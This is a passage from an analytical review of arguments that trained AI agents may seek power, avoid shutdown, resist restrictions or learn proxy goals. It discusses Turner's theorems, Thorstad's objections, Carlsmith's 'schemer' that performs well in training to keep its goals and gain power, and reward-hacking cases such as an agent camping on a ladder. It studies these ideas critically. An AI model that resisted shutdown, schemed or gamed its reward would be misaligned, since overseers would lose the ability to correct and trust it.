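The door and charger examples each concern a single task. Turner and colleagues look for actions that are best for *most* tasks in a given environment. Their environments, like those of Richens and colleagues, have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A task is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

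For example, suppose a robot must either switch itself off for good or drive into a yard with three parking bays, where it can stay in any bay forever. The four possible endings have four different rewards, and only the long-run average reward counts. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the endings, 6 give the highest reward to switching off and 18 give it to one of the bays. So in three quarters of the cases, the robot does best by staying on, though no reward function includes a term for survival.

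Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of counting by considering, for any reward function, all the ways of rearranging its values over the states. Suppose a choice leads to one of two separate regions, and the first contains a copy of every option in the second. Whenever a reward function makes the second region strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that makes the first strictly better. So at least as many rearrangements favour the first region as the second, which is what "most" means in their theorems.

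They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some range of reward functions, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can get under $R$ starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay in the state or move permanently to one other, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

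For agents that maximise average reward, the theorems imply that avoiding a permanent shutdown is best under most reward functions when several other long-term outcomes are possible. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The theorems do not prove that gaining power is always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues give an environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. If rewards are random, the move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour. The results about keeping options open also apply only when some choices close options off. A robot that drives past a charger and can easily turn back has not lost the option of charging.

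Two further claims in the paper are conjectures: that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and that more complex environments probably strengthen the incentive to seek power. The second bears directly on whether richer training environments make proxy goals more likely, but the paper supports it only with the intuition that there are often many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be.

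The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state, so they cover resources and options but not imperfect information. For information, Good and Blackwell support the third step.

We can apply the theorems to training by treating each task as a reward function. A company that gives its robot a thousand different errands in the same simulated town is sampling from the possible reward functions, and the robot will probably need to keep its options open for most of them. But the theorems count every rearrangement equally, while the company chooses its errands. For example, if every errand ended with an instruction to switch off, switching off would go with reward in every episode.

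### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Critics have objected to using these theorems to predict what trained systems will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that writers on the subject often conflate: that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals, and that many agents would actually pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

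Thorstad objects to the counting method because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent itself will shut down. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to having the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him much more likely to commit one. The theorems model neither the training environment nor how an agent learns its values, so they cannot show which rearrangements are likely.

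Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Someone might object that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. But if adding states makes no difference to the agent, the small number of shutdown states was never a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

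Dreamland is less of a problem for the third step of the training argument, because that step depends on how many training tasks favour an action, not on how many states there are. Adding a thousand ways to count sheep does not change which episodes earn reward unless the company also adds tasks that reward counting sheep.

Gallow reaches a partly similar conclusion to Turner and colleagues by a different method. He supposes that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, both about outcomes and about how it reaches them. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two, but in a series of choices it is more likely to pick acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose that an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine later prizes. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it has a one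 in ten chance of taking today's.

But having more choices doesn't always mean having more resources or a longer life. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, since only playing can lead to further choices. A tendency to keep options open can therefore make an agent less careful of its own survival. Whether the tendency leads to resource gathering depends on the decision, so we have to calculate the result for the charger example rather than infer it from a general theorem.

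*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the power-seeking claim. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many final goals, but accepts that it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's final goals. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In an online discussion, Elstner agreed that the theorems concern a selection from many possible agents, not any individual trained agent, but pointed to later work by Victoria Krakovna as more direct support for a claim about individual agents.

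Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies. The third step doesn't depend on that prediction, because it is only about which behaviour earns more reward during training. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the fourth step, which infers what the agent wants from what earned reward.

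### Restrictions and high-scoring paths

A more recent paper, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), tries to connect the theorems to training. It describes training as a search through possible systems that favours those with high scores. Behaviour that gains resources or abilities makes more high-scoring courses of action available, so the search should favour it. Controls that restrict a system rule out some of these courses of action, so the search should also favour resisting the controls.

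The first half of this argument matches the charger example, where extra charge puts the prize within reach. The second half holds only under certain conditions. If the company forbids its robot to cross private gardens, the rule reduces the robot's reward only when a garden is on the best route. Resisting the rule increases reward only if the robot can break it during training without losing more reward to penalties than it gains by saving time. Maier and colleagues answer that nobody can write a reliable penalty against all such behaviour, because nobody has defined it precisely enough. That is a reason to doubt that penalties can prevent all such behaviour, but it does not show that resistance increased reward in any particular training environment.

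The paper assumes instrumental convergence, citing Turner and colleagues in support, and adds no new theorem about power. It also argues that a trained system almost never fully meets its training objective, because the network has limited capacity, the training data are incomplete and the search stops early. This makes it harder to rely on theorems about optimal policies. Training could still push imperfect systems in the direction the theorems describe, but neither paper proves that it does.

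Even a proof of that would concern useful means, not final goals. If every episode has closed doors, an agent that looks to find the prize and an agent that looks because it values knowing what is behind doors both earn 0.9. Under Good's inequality, both have the same reason to look, and the power-seeking theorems rank their actions in the same way. If the doors were glass, the two agents could behave differently, because the one that values knowing for its own sake might still give up 0.1 of reward to look. How strongly training would correct this depends on how the agent learns.

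## When a useful means is learned as a goal

The fourth step of the argument is that training can turn a useful subgoal into a final goal. This step needs the most defence, because an agent that wants only the intended goal already has good reason to pursue the subgoal. If the delivery robot also valued full batteries for their own sake, it wouldn't deliver any extra parcels, and it might deliver fewer because it would stop to recharge unnecessarily. Rewarding only deliveries therefore seems to favour a robot that values only deliveries.

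### How much reward a proxy goal loses

The door example shows how strong this objection is. When a share $p$ of episodes have closed doors and the rest have glass ones, an agent that looks only when it needs to earns $1-0.1p$ on average, and one that values looking so much that it always looks earns 0.9. The difference is

$$(1-0.1p)-0.9=0.1(1-p)$$

When 30% of episodes have closed doors, the agent that always looks gives up 0.07 per episode. At 90% it gives up only 0.01, and if every door is closed it gives up nothing, since the two agents then behave identically. Meanwhile, the reward for looking at all keeps growing:

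| Episodes with closed doors | Gain from always looking instead of never looking | Further gain from looking only at closed doors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

The charger example gives the same formula, with $p$ as the share of episodes that start with too little charge. The more episodes a difficulty appears in, the weaker the pressure against valuing its solution for its own sake. The objection is therefore strongest in environments where the difficulty appears in some episodes but not others.

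A mild desire can escape this pressure altogether. Suppose an agent values each look as much as 0.05 of reward. Looking through glass doors would reduce its reward by 0.1 each time, so it never does, and throughout training it behaves exactly like an agent that wants only the prize. If a look later reduces its reward by only 0.02, it will look every time.

An agent might also value learning new facts instead of the act of looking. Glass doors would not distract this agent, because it can already see what is behind them. Training would correct its curiosity only in episodes where it could give up reward to learn something irrelevant, such as what is behind a third door that never hides the prize. A richer environment probably contains more of these distractions, but also more hidden facts that matter. It could strengthen or weaken the pressure against curiosity, depending on the proportion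 of each.

However, training does not encourage a proxy goal just by failing to discourage it strongly. When every door is closed, an agent that wants only the prize earns no more reward than one that wants to look, so which goal the agent learns depends on other things, such as the network's design, its starting point and the order in which it learns. A defender of the fourth step needs some reason to think that valuing the means is easier to learn, or that it sometimes earns more reward.

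### What a limited agent gains

One possible reason is that working out when to look takes effort. Suppose telling glass doors from closed ones reduces the reward by 0.02 in every episode. If 90% of episodes have closed doors, an agent that checks first and looks only when necessary earns 0.91 − 0.02 = 0.89, while an agent that always looks earns 0.9. In general, if a fraction $p$ of episodes have closed doors, always looking is better when deciding reduces the reward by more than $0.1(1-p)$. This favours a habit of looking, which is not yet a final goal, but it shows that the agent with the most precise behaviour does not always earn the most reward.

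*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who made a similar point about what people want. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about the final result. An agent without that understanding can do better if it also values some of the steps along the way.

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical problem, the optimal reward problem. It separates the designer's measure of success from the internal reward that the agent learns to maximise. The designer looks for the internal reward that makes a particular agent do best on the designer's measure:

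$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A(r)$ is the agent with internal reward $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn from a range of environments $P$, $h$ is the agent's lifetime history in that environment, and $F(h)$ measures how successful that lifetime was. The set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$ includes a reward that copies the designer's measure $F$, so the best internal reward can never do worse than that copy. This leaves open whether some other reward does better.

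One experiment tests this with hidden food. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It plans with a learned model of its world, but the model uses only what the bird currently observes, so it cannot account for which corridors the bird has just searched.

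The designer's measure is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. When the internal reward was for eating alone, the bird ate about 1 worm on average. Its model predicted food in places where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best internal reward the researchers found, the bird ate about 409. This reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the bird had not recently done in the same place, so most of the reward was for exploration, although the designer cared only about worms.

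In another experiment, food was inside two boxes placed in different corners of a larger grid. The agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward function gave the agent more reward for having a box half open than for most other states in which it was hungry, so it interacted with the boxes even while they were empty. By the time the food arrived, it had already learned how to reach and open them.

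This extra reward had to be the right size. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but it didn't stop to eat. The best one balanced rewards for playing with the boxes against rewards for eating.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limits to test whether these benefits come from them. They first let the bird see the worm from anywhere but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that planned zero steps ahead moved at random, and no internal reward could help it. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could always plan a route to the worm, so rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. Between these extremes, adding a reward for exploration helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

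They also ran the hidden-food experiment for longer and built two environments that the agent's model could not represent correctly. In one, the agent could not tell the two squares of a dark room apart. In the other, a fan blew it away from the food. The results, as worms eaten per 1,000 steps, were:

| Environment | Random movement | Reward for eating only | Best internal reward | Strongest comparison agent |
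|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the hidden-worm environment, the strongest agent kept track of which corridors it had searched since its last meal. A reward for exploration partly substituted for that memory, recovering about 65% of the strongest agent's performance. The reward helped only because the agent given it had imperfect information and also lacked a good way to deal with what it couldn't see.

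In the dark room experiment, the best internal reward heavily penalised the agent for being in places where its model made errors. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. Adding the penalty made the agent take the longer way round. A different limit therefore favoured a different internal goal, closer to an aversion to confusing places than to curiosity. The experiments do not support a general claim that real-world difficulties lead to a desire for information.

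The internal rewards were useful beyond the environments the researchers had tuned them for. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the fan environment, nearly as many as with the reward tuned for the fan. Two small grids are a narrow test, but they show the pattern the fourth step depends on, in which valuing certain means helps across environments.

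Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's. If so, the case for proxy goals should weaken as AI systems improve. But whether an agent is limited depends on the task as well as the agent. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a grid of nine squares but far too little in a city. A richer training environment could therefore leave even a very capable system in the middle range, where valuing a means helps most.

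### An outer search is not training

The researchers in these experiments chose the agent's internal reward with an outer search. They ran the agent with each candidate reward, counted how much it ate, and kept the reward with which it ate the most. The agent could not change its reward while learning. No agent started with a reward for eating and came to value exploration by itself.

The experiments therefore show that certain internal goals would help a limited agent, but not that gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks, would produce those goals. A large network might learn an internal score for judging its own plans, in which case gradient descent would take the place of the outer search. Such a score would be one of the learned objectives that Hubinger and colleagues described. But the birds in the experiments had no such network, so we can't infer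 from their success how likely a network is to learn one.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms give value to a means in a more ordinary way, by learning a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The charger gets a high estimate because deliveries often follow a visit to it. Singh and colleagues compare such estimates to what psychologists call secondary rewards, which an animal finds rewarding because it has learned that they predict a primary reward such as food. A secondary reward loses its appeal unless the animal often experiences it together with the primary one.

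The robot's estimate can fade in the same way. If visits to the charger stopped leading to deliveries, further learning would lower the estimate. This fits the objection well, because the robot values the charger only as long as visiting it predicts what the designers reward. But if the company stops training the robot and then moves it to a town where visiting the charger no longer helps, the estimate will stay high. The robot might keep going to the charger because of an outdated prediction, without having a final goal of recharging, but its behavior would look much the same as if it had one.

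### When the reward itself treats a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm can follow when an agent gets even a small reward for reaching a useful subgoal. Its example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where its reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal, where its reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state.

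Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 1/100. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps. Each round earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

Now suppose the designers' reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1. Making full rounds then earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent will therefore stay there, and its true reward will be −1 at every step, the lowest possible.

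The mistake is easy to make because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal, which makes it a very good state to be in. Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward, which the agent gets for being there, from its value, which also takes account of the reward the agent can expect later. In the example, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, almost matching the terminal goal's advantage of 99, even though its reward is lower.

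They say that a reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value under the best policy. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of slightly more than 2% is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal forever. The paper's main theorem is that, for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the agent will get the worst possible result if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

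This is possible because the environment has a high-reward state that the agent cannot visit often, and a high-value state that it can visit often but whose reward is well below average. The delivery robot could face the same conditions if parcels were rare and the charger was always available. The paper doesn't prove that every environment with these two properties is equally sensitive, and it leaves a more general theorem to later work.

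An AI that learns a reward function from people's choices can mistake a means for a goal. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream might enjoy vegetables, or might dislike them but want to be healthy. An AI assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the reward they expect to follow, a common learning method will recover the value function and treat it as the reward function.

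Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which it had to pass a ladder to get a key and finish a level. They used a learned reward function that gave the agent credit for reaching promising states. The agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. It could collect this credit any number of times, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

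The same thing could happen outside games, for example with an AI therapist. A therapist treating obsessive compulsive disorder may first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. If an AI therapist learns its reward from transcripts of good therapy, it may be rewarded for each short success. It could then get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would stop coming.

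In all these cases, the agent pursues the reward it receives, and the reward is wrong. The fourth step concerns an agent that receives the right reward and still develops the wrong goal. If the designers used the true reward in the three-state example, an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would lose 1 at every step, and training would push it to move on. An agent could keep a slightly confused final goal through such training only if it had no chance to stay there, perhaps because it always had to move on after one step. If it could stay there after training, the arithmetic above would apply. We therefore learn more from the paper about how harmful a slightly wrong goal could be than about how likely training is to produce one.

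The paper is compatible with the experiments with birds, where rewarding a means made the agent more successful, because the agents differ in their ability to plan. The bird could not plan its way to a hidden worm, and the reward for exploration compensated for that. The agent in the three-state example finds the behaviour that maximises its reward. A proxy goal that helps a weak system could therefore become harmful if the system gets better at planning and keeps the same goal. Sorg and colleagues chose a new internal reward for each planning depth, so their results don't show what happens when an agent's planning improves but its reward stays the same.

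### Whether a means can stay only a means

Another argument for the fourth step is that wanting something and being good at getting it may be hard to separate. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, after which he will receive billions of dollars to spend on good causes. Throughout, a machine adjusts his brain so that whatever led to better stacking becomes more likely.

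At first, the altruist cares about bricks only as a means to the money. Carlsmith thinks that as the machine improved his stacking, he would more plausibly learn to love good stacking and feel revulsion at badly laid bricks than keep his values unchanged. The machine could improve his stacking without affecting his altruism if a mind's goals and skills were separate. But his habits of attention and his tastes are part of what makes him good at the job, so improving his skill would probably change what he values too.

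The story makes the fourth step easier to believe, but it differs from the robot's training in an important way. The machine rewards brick-stacking itself, so one would expect it to produce a love of bricks, whereas the robot gets nothing for recharging unless a delivery follows. The story also relies on intuitions about human minds, and a neural network may separate goals from skills more than a human mind does, or less.

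There may also be no sharp line between means and ends. Ngo separates AI systems that want power as a means, systems that want it for its own sake, and systems that gain it without aiming for it. He notes that most of the debate has been about the first, and that few people have examined the second in depth. Carlsmith points out that people often seek power without a clear idea of what they want it for, and may not know whether they value it as a means or for its own sake. AI systems might be similar, though he warns that this could be anthropomorphism. Such an agent would be hard to classify even for someone who could read its thoughts.

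### How far a learned goal reaches

A final goal of gathering information could be harmless if the agent cared only about its current task. Carlsmith asks whether a model would develop goals that extend beyond the episode, which he defines as the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. In a common story he describes, the model first develops an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it correlates with good performance in training. Later it learns that it is in training and realises that training might change its goal. It then performs well to keep the goal and gain power to pursue it after training. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer.

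For example, designers might train a model to collect gold coins in many separate episodes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time may do just as well as one that wants coins only in the current episode, especially if it doesn't know that other episodes exist. Designers might also train an AI scientist that comes to want to understand as much about the universe as it can. Its curiosity would have started as a useful habit and become a goal that training cannot satisfy.

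Models may learn long-term goals because goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after the five minutes are over. But training directly penalises long-term goals whenever they reduce reward in the present episode. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get a low score. This is the same pressure as in the door example, and its strength depends on how often training forces the model to choose between the present episode and the future.

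Carlsmith takes the story seriously, but he sees the most obvious objection at the first stage, because someone has to explain why the model would develop such a goal. He considers the assumption that it will one of the weaker parts of the story. Curiosity and power may be useful in many episodes, but a model might still not pursue them beyond the episode. So even if the fourth step is correct, the more dramatic scenarios need a further argument about how far into the future the learned goal extends.

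### Other goals that training could produce

A model might also learn to want reward itself. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers this and several other possibilities for Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the work of a research engineer. The argument for reward as the learned goal is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes score lower than it could, and each time this happens, training will adjust it towards caring about its score.

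This argument would count against proxy goals and intended goals alike, but it depends on such conflicts arising in training. Kokotajlo replies that they may be very rare, that training lasts only a limited time, and that most people are not obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. He recommends *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by Alex Turner, the lead author of the paper on power-seeking. It takes the opposing view that reward changes an agent during training, but the agent need not be trying to get it. If Turner is right, a model may well end up wanting something other than reward, but that could be information, resources or what its designers intended.

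Kokotajlo counts useful subgoals as one kind of proxy. He suggests that an AI could develop a drive to learn because learning is often useful, a drive to accumulate resources, or something like boredom because repetitive situations are often traps. He also counts accidental correlates as proxies. For example, a model trained on thousands of video games might come to like rising scores, and be distracted from its office work by a score counter added to the screen.

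The main argument against the forecast that models will learn proxies is that the intended goal also predicts reward well. If many goals would lead to high scores in training, it is unclear why the model should learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. A further objection to predicting curiosity and resource gathering in particular is that they are only a small part of the possible proxies. They have some advantage over an arbitrary proxy because they are useful in many environments, but the intended goal has that advantage too if the designers reward it consistently.

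The forecast gives its authors' personal guesses about how likely each kind of goal is to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. For proxies, including useful subgoals, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each give 50% and Thomas Larsen gives 80%. The authors describe themselves as extremely uncertain. Agent-3 could have several kinds of goal at once, so the percentages for different kinds can add up to more than 100%. The estimates cover useful subgoals and accidental correlates together, so they don't show how likely Agent-3 is to have gathering information or resources as a final goal.

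The three are more confident that Agent-3 would have different goals in different circumstances, at 80%, 90% and 80%. For example, a delivery robot might aim only to deliver parcels when its battery is above half, and only to recharge when it is below half. In a town with a charger on every corner, its battery would rarely fall below half, so its designers might never notice the second goal.

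## What human evolution shows

Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence, and it did so where food was scarce and many dangers were hidden. It favoured traits that left more surviving descendants. Yet people want food, status, love and knowledge, often for their own sake, and few of them try to have as many descendants as they can. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), a set of slides on the economics of evolved desires, points out that people even give up having children to get other things. If reproductive success corresponds to reward, and human desires correspond to the goals a trained system learns, then useful subgoals have become final goals at least once.

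*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes an argument that writers on AI often make. They argue that evolution is the only process that has created a general intelligence, and that humans did not end up aiming at what evolution selected for, so nobody should expect alignment by default.

Ngo gave two reasons why selection did not make people want genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes: the concept was hard to build in, and having it would have added little. An ancestor who ate when hungry and looked after her children did most of what she would have done if she had been deliberately maximising her fitness. Similarly, in the door example, an agent that values looking for its own sake loses almost no reward when nearly all the doors are closed.

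These reasons explain why a desire for fitness did not replace the other desires, but not why selection favoured those desires in the first place. Economists have tried to explain that with formal models.

### A liking for food that corrects a mistake

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) model a person who can either eat or go without. Eating leads to reproductive success with probability $p$, and going without does so with probability $q$. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, because a rival may be guarding the food or a drought may make it dangerous to skip a meal. The person estimates each probability from a noisy signal.

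Selection can change how much people enjoy eating, but it can't give them a separate, accurate way of interpreting each kind of signal, so in the model, a person uses one rule for all signals. The person knows something about today's circumstances, but how well eating worked over many generations affects the decision only through the strength of an inherited liking for food.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the person and the act of eating is worth $y$. If $d$ is the person's estimate of $p-q$, they eat when $y+d$ is above zero. The liking that leads to the most reproductive success satisfies

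$$\mathbb{E}[\,p-q \mid d=-y\,]=0$$

In words, whenever the person is undecided, eating and going without should on average be equally good.

In one of the paper's examples, not eating always gives a one in three chance of success, while the chance from eating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person can see the exact chance from eating, but their impression of the chance from not eating is uninformative because it is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

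First suppose that the person doesn't enjoy eating at all. They are undecided when the two chances look the same. On those occasions eating really gives a chance of 1/2 on average, against 1/3 for going without, so a slight liking for food would improve their choices. With a liking of $y$, they are undecided when the chance from eating is $y$ lower than their impression of the alternative. Because that impression can't exceed 1, the chance from eating then lies between 0 and $1-y$, and averages half of $1-y$. The best liking makes this average equal to 1/3:

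$$\frac{1-y}{2}=\frac{1}{3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\frac{1}{3}$$

Without a liking for food, the person succeeds 50% of the time, no better than someone who eats at every opportunity. With it, they succeed about 52.5% of the time. Someone who knew the true chance of success from going without food would succeed about 55.6% of the time and would gain nothing from enjoying food. The liking therefore recovers a little under half of what the person loses by not knowing that chance. It has to be the right strength, because at $y=1$ the person always eats and succeeds only 50% of the time.

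Enjoying food would usually still be an advantage even with a better rule for interpreting signals, because a rule that works when going without food gives a one in three chance will fail when the chance is different. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that "in rich environments, evolution will routinely attach utilities to the actions" of agents that process information imperfectly. This gives some support to the idea that richer training environments make proxy goals more likely, provided that the variety of situations grows faster than the agent's ability to tell them apart.

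But the result doesn't fit the training argument exactly. The person in the model has imperfect information and ends up wanting food, but cannot look for more information, so the model gives no reason to expect curiosity.

The strength of a desire depends on what the agent fails to understand as well as on how useful the means is. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people don't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake if they enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it. Similarly, a delivery robot that fully understood how its battery affects its deliveries would gain nothing by valuing a full battery for its own sake, however often it had to recharge. This makes the fourth step of the argument harder to apply, because an agent can understand a means well even when that means is closely correlated with reward.

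### Too few children to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a person who learns about their surroundings by trial and error. The person faces a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown odds. They can't inherit knowledge of the odds in every place, but they can inherit desires that determine how much they value each outcome. Robson finds that if those desires reflect how many offspring each outcome produces on average, the person can adapt quickly to any odds by using a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities.

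Samuelson and Swinkels explain that a person who valued only descendants would learn badly in such a setting, because nobody has enough children to learn from. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of a surviving child in each year she lives on roots and a 30% chance in each year she lives on nuts. If she spent ten years on each diet and counted her children, she would have had more on nuts only about 60% of the time. If she liked the nutrients in nuts, she would prefer the better diet from the first meal.

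Some dangers give even less feedback. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, and a mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who try it will survive and avoid it afterwards. People who cross the swamp get no such warning before a fatal bite. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when someone believes the swamp is safe.

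An AI system in training usually has more chances to learn. The delivery robot can fall down the same stairs every day in the simulated town, and its developers can run millions of deliveries. This weakens the argument that training would produce desires to make up for a lack of feedback. The argument is stronger for long, expensive tasks in which the agent learns only at the end whether it has succeeded.

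In Robson's model, the desires aren't mistaken, and they would mislead people only if an outcome stopped producing the offspring it once did. Robson also shows that anyone following a rule that does as well as possible for all odds must in effect have exactly this utility function. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Robson's model also describes what selection would favour, which may differ from what happened to our ancestors.

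### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection works like the outer search that chose the simulated birds' internal rewards. A person is born with desires and then learns from experience, but what they learn doesn't change their genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that acts.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) treats this difference as decisive. The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment fails to keep up. The essay is mostly about abilities, but part of it is about goals. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while selection changes the species slightly once per generation. To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective left out human values, give it billions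 of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried two-level training, but on a far smaller scale. In one method, the inner level used 10 to 40 times more computing than the outer level, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-level computing.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers would learn nothing from its cars exploding.

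*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in concluding that, if we understand the mechanism behind the human case and it doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use evolution even as an illustration when forecasting AI progress. That standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Another reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, calls Pope's essay misleading about evolutionary history and disputes its central biological claim, that what other animals learn dies with them. That dispute bears more on how quickly human abilities grew than on what people want. Neither point answers the objection that selection and gradient descent act on different things.

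Pope also rejects the common comparison of our ancestors' world to training and the modern world to deployment. A person born today learns from scratch in modern surroundings, so Pope treats ancient and modern people as products of two separate training runs.

This is a good objection to a comparison with learned habits, but inherited desires are different. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which was useful when famine was likely and is harmful to people with plenty of food. Nobody has to learn this urge from scratch, so it resembles a reward function that a developer wrote for one environment and reused in another. The example shows that a desire for a resource can outlast its usefulness, as the fifth step requires, but not that an agent trained with the right reward will develop such a desire.

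### What a genome cannot specify

A genome is also limited in which goals it can specify, because it has to shape the brain before the brain has learned anything. It can specify a liking for sweet tastes much more easily than a liking for passing on genes, because a person learns the concept of a gene years after birth, if at all, and the genome can't fix in advance how the brain will represent that concept.

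Samuelson and Swinkels rely on the same limit. Small mutations can make people like carrots slightly more or less, and selection will keep whatever degree of liking works best, however complicated the reason. For people to be born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body, evolution would have to search through vastly more possibilities. They point out that people seem to have some inborn knowledge of grammar, but its basics can be described in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what we know about nutrition would take thousands.

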